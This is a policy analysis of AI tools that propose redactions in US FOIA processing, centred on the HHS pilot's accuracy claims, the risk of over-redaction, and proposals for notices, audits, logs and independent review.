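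Reports of this kind reveal little about the risk of over-redaction. MuckRock's volunteers read more than a hundred of them from 2023 and 2024. Like Baron and Wilczek, they found mostly ordinary litigation software. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation told MuckRock that two agencies with the same product may have paid for different features. So a reader can't tell from a product's name whether it removes duplicate emails or proposes what to withhold.

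### The HHS pilot

In a September 2025 notice, HHS (2025) announced that it intended to hire Anata without competition for its language-model pilot. It valued the six months of work at $3,678,300. HHS argued that its backlog and the lawsuits over it were too urgent for even limited competition, and that rival products were too inaccurate, failed its security requirements or would not be ready in time. It did not say how accurate a product had to be. It also acknowledged that nobody had successfully deployed Anata's system in a similar federal setting, so its evidence came from private companies and demonstrations.

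HHS's *OS* (2026), a privacy assessment that the department approved in July, lists the Anata AI Redaction Suite as still in its test phase. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*, released in November, briefly describes what the pilot system does and how fast it works. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence" and refers to what the privacy assessment describes as language models that look for meaning instead of only matching keywords and number patterns.

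The system HHS describes in the overview is almost certainly Anata's, although the overview doesn't mention Anata or FRED. The privacy assessment covers a tool with the same job in the department's central FOIA office, and the department's 2026 report lists only one language-model pilot there. The system is likely also FRED, but this is unconfirmed. The Post described a tool that HHS was developing with a contractor, which fits Anata. But the Medicare agency is building its own redaction tool, and no published HHS document connects the name FRED with either tool.

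According to the overview, the system takes in records in many formats and identifies duplicates. It then helps staff decide which records are responsive and proposes redactions for privacy, for trade secrets and other commercial information, and for "other reasons consistent with the statute". HHS had also just connected it to the department's record systems so FOIA staff can run searches themselves, which means one system can now influence every step from the search to the finished redaction.

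HHS writes that the system considers context, gives reasons for every decision, and refers to agency guidance and the requirements of the particular case. This improves on the Amsterdam experiment, in which models judged one sentence at a time. If each reason identifies the guidance behind it, an auditor could find every redaction that relied on a doubtful paragraph of that guidance. But HHS does not say whether requesters will see the reasons or mention foreseeable harm.

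### Who does the first review

The overview describes two levels of review. The AI speeds up the first, which leaves HHS analysts more time for difficult judgments at the second. HHS also states that human analysts review and approve every suggestion.

According to the privacy assessment, the first-level reviewers are legal reviewers with security clearance, who open the records in Anata's software and can accept, change or add redactions. HHS staff then check the redactions and decide what to release. The assessment also mentions training for Anata contractors with "review responsibilities", so at least some first-level reviewers may work for the company that supplies the tool. That company has an interest in its product appearing accurate, so HHS should not rely on those reviewers alone to measure the tool's errors.

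This arrangement affects how to read the overview's main accuracy claim, that "records submitted for HHS review" have had an error rate below 5%. If legal reviewers correct the AI's suggestions before submitting the records, the rate reflects the work of both, and the AI alone could be wrong much more often. For example, if 12% of its redactions were wrong and the reviewers removed two-thirds of the bad ones, about 4% of the remaining redactions would be wrong, and HHS could truthfully report a rate under 5%. That would be a good result for requesters, but it would depend on reviewers continuing to catch the mistakes as the volume grew.

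### 148,813 redactions in eight hours

In the overview's first case study, the system processed 1,102 documents totaling 13,089 pages in 8 hours and 4 minutes. It applied 148,813 redactions, about 11 per page and five per second. HHS says the system missed no names, personal addresses or identifying numbers in the pages that people checked.

Eleven redactions a page is a lot, but it does not by itself show over-redaction. The number needed depends on the document, and might range from none for a press release to 50 for a page from a list of patients. HHS does not describe the documents or break the redactions down by exemption, so nobody outside the department can tell whether 11 is reasonable.

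The claim about missed names is also weaker than it looks because HHS does not say how many pages people checked or whether the pages were chosen at random. If they checked 300 random pages and found no missed names, up to about 1% of all the pages, or 131, could still contain one. If they checked only 50, the limit would be about 6%, or 760 pages.

FOIA does not protect every name, so if the system left no name visible on the checked pages, it hid names that HHS should probably have released. HHS may have meant only that no *exempt* name was visible, which would mean the check found no leaks. Even then, HHS would also need a figure for names hidden by mistake, which the overview does not give.

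The other case studies are about speed. In a separate test, the system processed 44,811 pages in 19 hours and 16 minutes with what HHS calls "maximum accuracy", but the overview gives neither an error rate nor the number of redactions. The system also reviewed a spreadsheet of 17,457 cells in 2 minutes and 29 seconds. A larger job of 231,457 cells took "a few days", although it would have taken about 33 minutes at the same pace. Some cells held more than 1,100 words, which may explain the difference, or the longer time may include human checks. HHS could clarify this by reporting machine time and staff time separately.

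### What "under 5%" could mean

An error rate is a fraction, and HHS does not say what it divided by what. It also does not say whether the rate applies to the 13,089 pages in the first case study. If it does, the phrase could have very different meanings:

| What HHS may have counted | Upper limit for these pages | What it would show about over-redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong redactions, as a share of all redactions | About 7,400 redactions | The wrongful-withholding rate |
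| Pages with at least one mistake | About 650 pages | Little, if leaks and over-redactions are combined |
| Documents with at least one mistake | 55 documents | Little, for the same reason |
| Exempt items missed, as a share of all exempt items | Unknown | Nothing |
| Words wrongly hidden or wrongly left visible, as a share of all words | About 196,000 words, at 300 words a page | Very little |

In the first case, a limit of 7,400 wrong redactions would be a respectable result. It might well be better than human reviewers achieve, although nobody has measured HHS staff on the same pages. That is still a large number of errors for the people who requested the records, and the errors could be concentrated in the passages they care about most.

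The last case is the most misleading because most words on a page are not exempt. If each redaction covered two words on average, the system hid about 298,000 of the roughly 3.9 million words. Even if it hid 190,000 of those wrongly, or nearly two-thirds, it could still have treated more than 95% of all the words correctly. An error that large is unlikely, but a rate calculated this way would not rule it out.

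The rate also depends on how HHS looked for mistakes. Analysts who checked finished redactions would probably have found fewer mistakes than analysts who worked from unredacted copies, partly because of automation bias.

### How long a full check takes

Suppose an analyst spends five seconds on each of the 148,813 redactions. That is enough time to glance at a telephone number, though not to consider whether a paragraph of advice would cause harm. The check would take

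148,813 × 5 seconds = 744,065 seconds ≈ 207 hours

or about 26 working days of eight hours. The machine needed eight hours in total. If one redaction in ten deserved two minutes of thought and the rest five seconds, the check would take about 682 hours, or 85 working days.

Human review is still possible with these totals. Twenty-six analysts could do the faster check in a day, and they could approve many redactions together, since the same name may appear hundreds of times. Approving a name once for a whole file saves time, but a wrong decision is then repeated everywhere the name appears.

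HHS compares the one day the tool took with the "voluminous reviewer-days" that manual review would have required, but leaves out the time people spend checking the tool's work. An analyst redacting a page a minute without the tool would finish the batch in 218 hours, only slightly longer than it would take to check each of the tool's redactions for five seconds. Difficult records take much longer than a minute a page, so the tool could still save a lot of time. But reviewers under pressure can save much more by checking less, as the Epstein review's target of 29 seconds a page showed. At that pace, they would have about two and a half seconds for each redaction in the HHS batch and no time to read the visible text.

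The overview is also unclear about how many pages people reviewed in the pilot. HHS writes that analysts approve all suggestions, but its claim about missed names covers only "the pages manually reviewed", which implies that some pages were not. The two statements would be consistent if the eight-hour run was a speed test and HHS released nothing from it without a full review. HHS could clarify whether this was the case.

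### The figures that would settle the question

HHS could find out fairly easily whether the tool over-redacts, because it already records much of the data it needs. According to the privacy assessment, the software logs the AI's suggestions and what reviewers did with them. HHS could publish how many suggestions reviewers accepted, removed or changed, and how many redactions they added, for each exemption and level of review.

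A low removal rate would be hard to interpret. If reviewers remove 3% of the AI's suggested redactions, the AI may be right about the other 97%, or the reviewers may have stopped looking closely. HHS could tell the difference by planting some redactions over plainly releasable text without telling the reviewers which ones. Suppose the reviewers remove 60 of 100 planted redactions. If they also catch 60% of the AI's own mistakes, then about 5% of the AI's redactions are wrong, and 2% remain after the reviewers remove 3%. The planted redactions would have to be about as hard to spot as the AI's real mistakes, which takes some care to arrange.

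In the most informative comparison, two groups of analysts would redact the same random set of pages, one without the tool and the other using it as they normally do. Suppose staff without the tool would have made nine redactions a page, or about 118,000 in the whole batch. The total with the tool would then be about 31,000 higher. Those additional redactions could be exempt details that tired people overlook or text that HHS should have released. Independent auditors could sample them to find out which. They would also need to sample redactions that both groups made, because staff and the tool may make the same mistakes.

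HHS should also report the pages it withholds in full and the records it sets aside as non-responsive or duplicate, because a count of redactions would not include them.

Some of the logs contain the exact text that the software redacted, and HHS keeps these for 18 months. Other logs, which go to the department's security systems, record actions but not the text. HHS keeps FOIA case files for at least six years after its final action, so it could still have a redacted record long after deleting the best evidence of how the redactions were made. Deleting sensitive text is sensible for privacy, and the original records may still exist, but HHS could keep a record of each redaction's origin without keeping the redacted words.

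The privacy assessment lists evaluating the accuracy of suggested exemptions as one use of the personal data in the system, which shows that HHS intends to test the tool. The results would be far more useful to requesters than a pages-per-hour figure.

### One instruction, thousands of requests

People and models can have the same average error rate but different patterns of error. Suppose an ambiguous rule about employees' names comes up once in each of 1,000 requests. If 1,000 reviewers each have a 10% chance of misreading it, about 100 requesters will have a name wrongly redacted. If one model handles every request and its instructions have a 10% chance of containing the same misreading, the average over many such rules is also 100, but for any one rule the error affects either all 1,000 requesters or none.

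Statisticians describe this with the correlation between mistakes, ρ (rho), which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. For *n* requests with an error rate of *p*, the standard deviation of the number of mistakes, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average, is

√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ])

| Who applies the rule | ρ | Average number of wrong redactions | Standard deviation |
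|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who err independently | 0 | 100 | 9 |
| Reviewers who share some training | 0.05 | 100 | 68 |
| One model with one instruction | 1 | 100 | 300 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic for human reviewers, because they attend the same courses and copy one another's habits. Even a small correlation makes a large difference over 1,000 requests. A model's mistakes will not all be identical, because it may apply the same rule differently in different documents. But an agency that replaces many people's judgments with one set of instructions will move toward the bottom row.

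Those instructions come from at least three places. The first is the prompt, which tells the model what to look for. In the Amsterdam experiment, changing how Qwen was prompted raised the number of wrongly flagged sentences more than fivefold. An agency that added "when in doubt, redact" to a prompt would affect every doubtful passage from then on. If a supervisor gave staff the same advice, they would apply it less consistently, because some would forget it and others would disagree.

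Agency guidance can also cause over-redaction. A manual written before 2016 would not include the foreseeable-harm test. An experienced analyst might know which paragraphs are out of date, but a model given the whole manual may apply them anyway. If Homeland Security processed 120,000 requests with an AI tool, and one bad paragraph in its guidance led the tool to wrongly redact a passage in one of every 20, 6,000 people would receive a record with the same mistake.

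The vendor also makes choices, such as which model to use, how to split long documents and how certain the model must be before it suggests a redaction. Agencies may never see some of these defaults, and an update could change them suddenly. If several agencies bought the same product, the change could affect all of their requesters at once. HHS has a partial safeguard because Anata's programmers must review and test code changes before using them. Such tests typically check whether the software still works. To catch a change in how much it withholds, someone would also have to run the old and new versions on the same set of pages and compare the redactions.

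Training could have a similar effect. In its 2025 notice, HHS described Anata's technology as trained on "HHS-specific records and data sets". If these included past redactions, the model may have learned to repeat the department's over-redactions. Adam Marshall, the FOIA lawyer, raised this risk with MuckRock. HHS has since said it will not train the AI on personal information collected in the system. This protects the people named in the records but does not show what the model had already learned.

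Mistakes that share a cause are easier to find and fix than scattered ones. If a bad instruction caused one in every 20 redactions, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. But the auditor has to recognize the mistake, and an auditor who relies on the same guidance as the model will probably approve it.

### Faster release and easier secrecy

Agencies have strong reasons to try these tools. The Education Department took an average of 171 days to process a simple request in fiscal 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute, and AI is adding to the demand. David Cuillier, who studies FOIA at the University of Florida, estimated that AI helped write at least 29% of the requests the department received in July, compared with almost none before 2025 (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review). Companies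 that turn public records into sales leads are also sending bulk requests to governments across the country, and two of them each send about 180,000 a year.

If agencies can't process requests faster, governments may restrict access to records. Some states have already passed laws that make it easier to deny requests, according to Newsroom America. A requester could reasonably prefer an imperfect redaction tool to a law that lets an agency ignore the request.

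Faster redaction could also help people who never file a request. On November 24, HHS opened Radical Transparency, a website that puts tens of thousands of government records in one searchable place (HHS, 2026). HHS expects its pilot system to help it publish records quickly and without waiting for requests. Robles (2026) reports in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* that the department wants a more efficient and responsive FOIA program. Agencies can also point out that a named official remains responsible for each release and that staff can reject any AI suggestion, which gives requesters more protection than a fully automatic system would.

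Cuillier, however, told the Post that AI could give the government "a very powerful tool for secrecy". The pilot's speed supports his concern. Drawing 148,813 boxes by hand at ten seconds each would take about 413 hours, so hiding small details throughout a large release used to require a lot of staff. An official can now adopt a broader reading of an exemption and have it applied to 13,000 pages the same day. Nobody has shown that an agency has done this, but officials who fear leaks could produce the same result without bad intentions by repeatedly asking the vendor to make the tool a little more careful.

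Publishing records proactively doesn't remove this risk. Someone who doubts a redaction on the HHS website would normally have to file their own request and wait for an answer before they could appeal. Human approval is also a weak defense if reviewers have only a few seconds for each redaction.

AI tools can speed up disclosure while increasing over-redaction. Suppose staff working by hand release 10,000 pages a month and wrongly hide 5% of the releasable text, while staff using a tool release 50,000 similar pages and wrongly hide 15%. The public can then read the equivalent of 42,500 pages of releasable text instead of 9,500. But a reporter whose request would have been among the first 10,000 pages gets less text than before, and the missing text may include the paragraph that explains a decision. An agency that measures only pages per hour would miss this loss.

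## Rules and proposals for holding disclosure AI to account

No federal rule specifically requires an agency to measure how much releasable text its AI tools hide. FOIA still applies to the redactions, because the law makes the agency responsible for them. A redaction must meet the same legal tests whether an analyst, a contractor or a model proposed it, and a requester can contest it on the same grounds. But FOIA does not require the agency to disclose that it used a model, so the requester may not know to ask about one.

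### The rules that apply now

In 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memo M-25-21, which directed agencies to adopt minimum safeguards for "high-impact AI". AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*. The safeguards include training the people who oversee the AI, offering remedies or appeals to those it affects, and stopping any high-impact use that doesn't meet the requirements, according to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. If an agency waives a safeguard, it must publish the waiver and its reasons.

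FOIA processing is not among the AI uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact in M-25-21. Adam Marshall, the FOIA lawyer, calls this omission a mistake in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. An agency could still decide that its redaction tool is high-impact, since withholding a record affects a legal right. But it could also argue that the tool's output is not the principal basis for the decision because analysts approve every redaction, though this argument is weak if the analysts don't check the redactions carefully.

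Adding FOIA to the list would help, but probably less than it seems, because agencies already promise human oversight and requesters can already appeal. The main gain would be that an agency would have to publish a reason for skipping the safeguards.

Agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. The National Archives (NARA) lists a FOIA pilot and a test of AI search on presidential emails. A reporter can learn from such a list that a tool exists, but not how often it is wrong. Alexander Howard, a former member of the FOIA Advisory Committee, wants weekly inventories and argues in *AI and FOIA* that government code should be open to FOIA requests. Weekly inventories would be most useful if they included changes to existing tools, because an update can quickly alter thousands of redactions.

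The Justice Department could fill some of these gaps through its Office of Information Policy (OIP), which advises agencies on FOIA. In March 2024, a subcommittee suggested in its report to the FOIA Advisory Committee (2024) that OIP consider guidance on telling requesters when an agency had used AI to search for records, redact them or write the reply. The suggestion appeared in the report's closing remarks. The report's only numbered recommendation on AI was that agencies ask vendors for information about their products. By September 30, 2026, OIP had issued no AI guidance, according to Marshall, who served on the subcommittee. OIP has lost two directors since early 2025, which probably made issuing guidance harder. The 2026 FOIA Advisory Committee left it to the next committee to evaluate what AI could do for FOIA offices.

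Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board introduced in 2019, covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Before using one, a department must assess its likely impact and publish the assessment. It must also tell people how to challenge a decision. The directive applies to decisions that affect legal rights, and Canadians have a legal right to request federal records, so it appears to cover a tool that suggests redactions, even if an official approves them.

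A Canadian department could still underestimate the harm. The directive sorts systems into four levels, partly by how long their effects last and how easily someone can reverse them. A wrongful redaction that nobody notices may last as long as the record does, but it could seem easy to reverse because the requester can complain.

### Notice to requesters

The 2024 subcommittee suggested placing a notice about AI in the reply to each requester, on the agency's website, or in its annual report to OIP. It also wanted OIP to collect the information on FOIA.gov as open data. Ronald Capaldi, writing in a journal for administrative law judges, would go further and require agencies to explain publicly how they use AI on requests, according to the Brechner FOI Project's *Study* (2025).

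A sentence on a website that the agency "may use AI" would be nearly useless. A notice in the reply letter that named the tool and the task could be much more useful. For example, a requester who knew that a model had proposed the Exemption 5 redactions could ask on appeal for someone to review those pages without seeing the model's suggestions. The notice would add one line to a standard letter. The subcommittee also pointed out that disclosure could help an agency defend its search in court.

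Notifying requesters that AI was used to redact records would not show whether the tool was over-redacting. It might also lead them to appeal AI redactions more often, even if these were no worse than others, so a rise in appeals after the notices began would be hard to interpret.

### Tests and audits

Under Marshall's framework, an agency would first rank each FOIA task by the risk of using AI, meaning the probability and severity of harm. He takes this definition of risk from the European Union's AI Act. The agency would then test whether the tool advances FOIA's purpose, which he describes as releasing as much non-exempt information as possible, as quickly as possible.

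The ranking depends on figures that agencies don't have, because nobody knows how likely a tool is to withhold text wrongly until someone has checked its redactions. Complaints are a poor guide because they reveal leaks far more often than over-redactions. It would be better to run the second part first, as a small trial, and use the results to rank the risk.

In the second part, Marshall's example is whether an AI search tool shortens response times, which an agency can easily check from dates it already records. It is harder to check whether a redaction tool helps the agency release more of what the law requires, because someone has to read the withheld text. An agency that published only response times would not reveal any increase in over-redaction.

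Capaldi proposes algorithmic audits to monitor how agencies use AI in the FOIA process. Such an audit could detect a rise in wrongful withholding, but only if the auditors decided for themselves which passages in a sample should be withheld. If they compared the tool's decisions with the agency's past redactions, as the State Department did with its cables, a tool that repeated the agency's mistakes would pass.

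Howard wants "risk-limiting audits" wherever the public cannot inspect a model, with the results open by default. In elections, where the term comes from, officials check random paper ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the announced winner won or have counted every ballot. Howard leaves the details for FOIA open, but the idea adapts well. An agency would set the highest error rate it would accept, then have people reread random redactions until they had shown that the true rate was lower or had reviewed the whole batch. An accurate tool would need only a small sample, and the agency would finish any full review before releasing the records.

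Redactions are harder to audit than election results. An election has a known set of paper ballots and fairly clear rules for reading them, but two FOIA lawyers can disagree about whether a paragraph is exempt. The agency would have to decide before the audit how to count disputed passages. Otherwise, it could pass by resolving every doubt in its own favor.

### Logs, indexes and explanations

Most agencies already publish some kind of FOIA log, a list of the requests they receive. The FOIA Advisory Committee's *Statutory Reform Subcommittee Final Report and Recommendations* recommends that Congress require standard, machine-readable logs every quarter, or twice a year from agencies that receive fewer than 100 requests. Each entry would have at least 13 fields, including the subject, the dates, the result and the exemptions cited. Agencies would also send the logs to the Justice Department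 to post on FOIA.gov.

These logs would make it much easier to compare agencies, but they would not reveal over-redaction. Suppose an agency releases a 50-page file with three names blacked out. A year later, with a new tool, it releases a similar file with 300 redactions. The logs would list both as partial releases under Exemption 6. Partial releases are the most common outcome, so the change could affect most requests without showing up in the logs.

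Agencies could fix part of this by adding fields for the number of pages released, the number of redactions under each exemption, the number of pages withheld in full, and the name and version of any AI tool. Redaction software can count most of this automatically. If redactions per page under Exemption 5 doubled in the month after an update, anyone could see it, and an auditor could check whether the increase was justified.

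Another proposal would have the software document its own work. For each request, it would record the search terms, the record systems it searched and the reasons it set records aside. It would also list the exemption claimed for every redaction in a Vaughn index, which agencies normally prepare only for court. The software would work on a copy and leave the original intact, and people would check the results.

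If the model wrote an index explaining each redaction, ordinary requesters could get something that now usually requires a lawsuit. They could also search a long index for every redaction made for the same reason. But the model that made a mistake would also write the entry justifying it. If it mistook an official's office number for a private one, the entry would read "private telephone number" and the requester would have no reason to doubt it. Entries would be more useful if they gave facts that someone outside the agency could check, such as a document's date, its author's job and the decision it concerned.

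The index may be more valuable to an auditor than to a requester, because it would give the auditor the complete list of redactions needed to draw a random sample. Agencies should therefore keep the list even when they don't trust its explanations.

Like the index, the AI agent that Baron and Wilczek imagine answering requesters' questions could make a wrong redaction sound reasonable. A less ambitious part of their plan might expose more mistakes. They would like FOIA.gov to let people search by meaning instead of keywords across all the records agencies have released, and to group those records by topic. A requester could then look for another copy of a redacted email, perhaps from a different agency that left the redacted text visible. This would work only for records with more than one released copy, and the agency that released more might be the one that made the mistake. But the requester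 would not need access to the hidden text or cooperation from the agency that withheld it.

### A FOIA court and fresh review

The FOIA Advisory Committee also wants Congress to create a court that hears only FOIA cases, with judges who are experts in access law. Requesters filed 997 FOIA suits in 2025, 65% of them in the federal trial court in Washington. In 2021 one of that court's judges complained that FOIA made up almost a quarter of its civil cases, some of which took years. The committee could not agree whether the new court should hear every FOIA case. Giving it every case would make the law more uniform, but requesters who live far away and have little money might find it harder to sue.

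A specialized court might handle disputes about AI better than a busy general one. Its judges would see the same tools repeatedly and could learn which questions to ask. They could order a random sample of redactions, as the judge in the Rosenberg case did. But they would see very few cases. The 997 suits amount to about one for every 670 requests that ended with something withheld in fiscal 2025, and agencies report that missed deadlines, not redactions, are the most common cause of lawsuits.

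The committee's related proposal could matter more in the cases that do arise. The committee asks Congress to reaffirm that judges must decide disputes from scratch. It believes courts have gradually come to trust agencies' sworn statements, especially on national security and law enforcement. Scholars it cites put the government's success rate at 90%. Like the results of appeals, that figure is weak evidence of how many redactions are correct.

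AI makes it riskier for judges to defer to an agency's sworn statement justifying its redactions. Suppose a model proposes a redaction and drafts the reason, a hurried analyst approves both, and an agency lawyer copies the reason into the statement. If the judge then defers to it, three people have handled the case and none has considered the text independently. A judge who reads even a sample of the redacted passages would provide that independent check.

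### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Would it reveal a rise in wrongful withholding? | Who would see the data? | Could an agency refuse? | Cost to the FOIA office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of AI use | No | Requesters and the public | Yes, unless a rule requires it | A line in each letter |
| Agency tests | Yes, if people reread withheld text | The agency, unless it publishes them | Yes | Staff time for a trial |
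| Outside audits | Yes, on the same condition | Auditors, and the public if they publish | Not if Congress requires them | Supplying records and context |
| Standard logs | No, though added fields could show more redaction | Everyone | Not if Congress requires them | Low once the software is set up |
| Machine-made index | Not by itself | Requesters and auditors | Yes, outside court | Checking the entries |
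| AI agent for requesters | No | Mainly the requester | Yes | High at first, with possible savings later |
| FOIA court and fresh review | Only in contested cases | The judge, and partly the requester | No | Time spent on lawsuits |

The cost column matters because FOIA offices are short of staff. The FOIA Advisory Committee writes that FOIA professionals "are drowning", and some of its 52 focus group participants wished for AI-assisted redaction. Requiring staff to document every suggestion by hand would probably slow releases or lead them to fill in forms carelessly. Software should collect the data wherever possible, and people outside the FOIA office should do most of the rereading.

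Agencies can also ignore most advice. By the committee's count, the government had wholly or partly adopted 35 of the 67 recommendations the committee made in its first five terms. In 2025 OIP asked agencies to report their progress on these recommendations, but it dropped the question in 2026. Seven of the committee's 11 new recommendations are for Congress, including the logs, the court and fresh review, and these seven can't take full effect without legislation.

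### Vendor secrecy

If someone requests details of a commercial tool, such as the Google, Microsoft and Veritone products that Yildirim described, the agency may withhold them as trade secrets or confidential business information. According to the Brechner FOI Project, Capaldi wants Congress to clarify that agencies cannot use the trade-secret exemption to hide the procedures that contractors develop for processing requests.

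His proposal is sensible, but an auditor can measure a tool's errors without seeing its code. The agency can run the tool on test records and give the auditor the results. Secrecy becomes a bigger problem when the auditor finds too many errors and wants to know why. The cause might be a prompt the agency wrote, a default setting or a change in the vendor's model, and perhaps only the vendor can tell which.

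Record-keeping rules treat custom and commercial software differently. According to NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), software is a federal record if an agency writes it, pays a contractor to write it, or modifies a commercial product so much that the code becomes unique. An ordinary commercial product would not qualify, though agencies would still have to keep records of how they bought it and how it generally operates. The public could therefore have a stronger claim to information about a custom tool than about an ordinary commercial one, even if both made the same decisions.

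Agencies can avoid much of this conflict when they sign the contract. They could require the vendor to permit independent tests, give notice of every update and keep the old version available long enough for a comparison. The contract should also allow publication of the test results, because a vendor whose tool did badly might otherwise argue that releasing its error rate would harm its business. That harm would be real, but it is a poor reason to withhold the error rate from requesters.

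### Privilege and missing prompts

A prompt may reveal more about over-redaction than the vendor's code. If an agency told a model to withhold any passage that might embarrass a senior official, that instruction alone would prove over-redaction. The agency might try to protect its prompts under Exemption 5 as internal deliberations or, if its lawyers wrote them, as legal advice.

That claim is reasonable for a draft prompt that a lawyer proposed and the agency rejected, but much weaker for a prompt in daily use. FOIA requires agencies to publish staff manuals that affect the public, and a prompt that governs thousands of redactions has much the same role. The law does not mention prompts, so courts may have to decide whether this requirement covers them. Some prompts will contain details that deserve protection, such as victims' names or investigative methods the model has to look for. The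 agency could redact those and release the rest.

A requester can get a prompt only if the agency kept it. In its August 2026 guidance, NARA told agencies that using AI does not by itself create a federal record. A prompt is likely to be a record if the agency saves it in its own system and staff share it or use it for official business. NARA gives the example of an agency that requires FOIA staff to keep their search prompts in case it later has to describe the search in court. Agencies can choose whether to adopt this practice, and the example does not cover redaction prompts.

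The guidance leaves other gaps. Some AI products let users switch their activity log on or off, and if an employee keeps a log only as a personal reminder, NARA considers it likely to be a personal file. Material that stays on an outside platform such as ChatGPT does not necessarily count as received by the agency. Agencies may also destroy federal records classed as "intermediary" once they have created the next version. An agency might put a model's first set of redactions in that category and delete it when staff finish the final copy. Nobody could then tell which redactions the model had proposed or how many the staff had rejected.

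Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn that agencies that create no records of their AI use effectively shield their decisions from oversight. FOIA partly addresses this problem because it covers more material than the record-keeping law. A prompt that is not a federal record could still be subject to a FOIA request if it exists when the request arrives.

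The U.S. Army has a stricter rule, set out in its memo *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025). The people responsible for an AI system must keep all user interactions, including prompts and the AI's output, as official records, and the system must let someone trace and audit them. *Army CIO Issues Guidance on AI Compliance With Records Management, FOIA* (Edwards, 2025) reports that Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, signed the memo. The memo does not prove that every Army office complies, but a smaller agency would struggle to argue that the rule is impossible when one of the largest agencies has adopted it.

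Keeping complete logs is risky because they can contain the text that the agency wants to protect. For most audits, the prompt, the model version, the position of each suggestion and the reviewer's response would be enough. The auditor could use the positions to look up the words in the original record.

### Who should read the hidden text

An auditor needs access to protected text, enough independence to report bad results, and time to read a fair sample. Few existing candidates have all three.

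Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, have a legal right to their agency's records, know its systems, and can interview its staff. But the president can remove them, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025. Their results would also be hard to compare if each one designed a separate audit, so they would need a common method and definition of an error.

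OIP is a poor choice to audit disclosure AI because it belongs to the Justice Department, which defends agencies when requesters sue. OGIS, the FOIA ombudsman, is more neutral, but it has 10 staff members and already helps about 6,000 requesters a year. In 2022 the committee recommended giving OGIS the power to read disputed records privately and make binding decisions, but OGIS could not get the money even to study the idea. OGIS is also part of the National Archives, which is testing its own FOIA tool, so another body should audit that tool.

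The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, is probably the best choice for now because it is outside the executive branch and has experience with sensitive records. The FOIA Advisory Committee criticizes GAO's FOIA audits as infrequent and inconsistent, which Congress could correct by ordering one every year. Members of Congress are less suited to reading the records. They may misjudge a hidden name because they do not know why it is in the record, as happened with the Epstein files. They also choose what to read for political reasons, so their findings cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

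More than 80 countries and some US states have an independent body that oversees access to records. Ohio lets people file a complaint for $25 without a lawyer, and its system costs about 8 cents per resident a year. At the same rate, a national version would cost about $27 million a year. Federal agencies spent $50.7 million on FOIA lawsuits in fiscal 2025. The comparison is rough because federal cases are often harder and some lawsuits would continue. If a complaints body waited for people to notice a bad redaction, it would miss the ones nobody noticed, as courts do.

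The committee's most promising idea is to regularly audit randomly chosen responses that nobody appealed. Auditors would read the unreleased records in private and could find the ordinary mistakes that requesters miss, whether people or software made them. However, the committee is only asking Congress to fund a study of this and other reforms, and its similar request in 2022 went unfunded.

The audits themselves need not be expensive. Suppose an auditor checked 1,770 withheld passages a year at each of 25 large agencies, which is roughly enough to detect a rise in the error rate from 10% to 13%. If two people spent ten minutes each on every passage, the work would take

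25 × 1,770 × 2 × 10 minutes = 885,000 minutes = 14,750 hours

or about eight full-time staff. At $200,000 each, they would cost $1.6 million, around 3% of what agencies spend on lawsuits. Many passages would take longer than ten minutes, because the auditors would have to learn whether a decision was still open or what harm the agency feared. Even at half an hour each, the cost would be under $5 million.

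Auditors could expose secrets or private details, and agencies may object for that reason. The risk would be small if auditors read the redacted passages on the agency's own computers and published only totals for each exemption. Some agencies already let contractors handle unredacted records, so they have little reason to refuse government auditors the same access.

An audit also needs a consequence. GAO can recommend that an agency reprocess its records but cannot order it to, and a judge can order this only after someone sues. Congress could cap the error rate and require any agency that exceeds the cap to review the whole batch again. Without such a rule, an agency could report that a fifth of its redactions were wrong and leave them in place.
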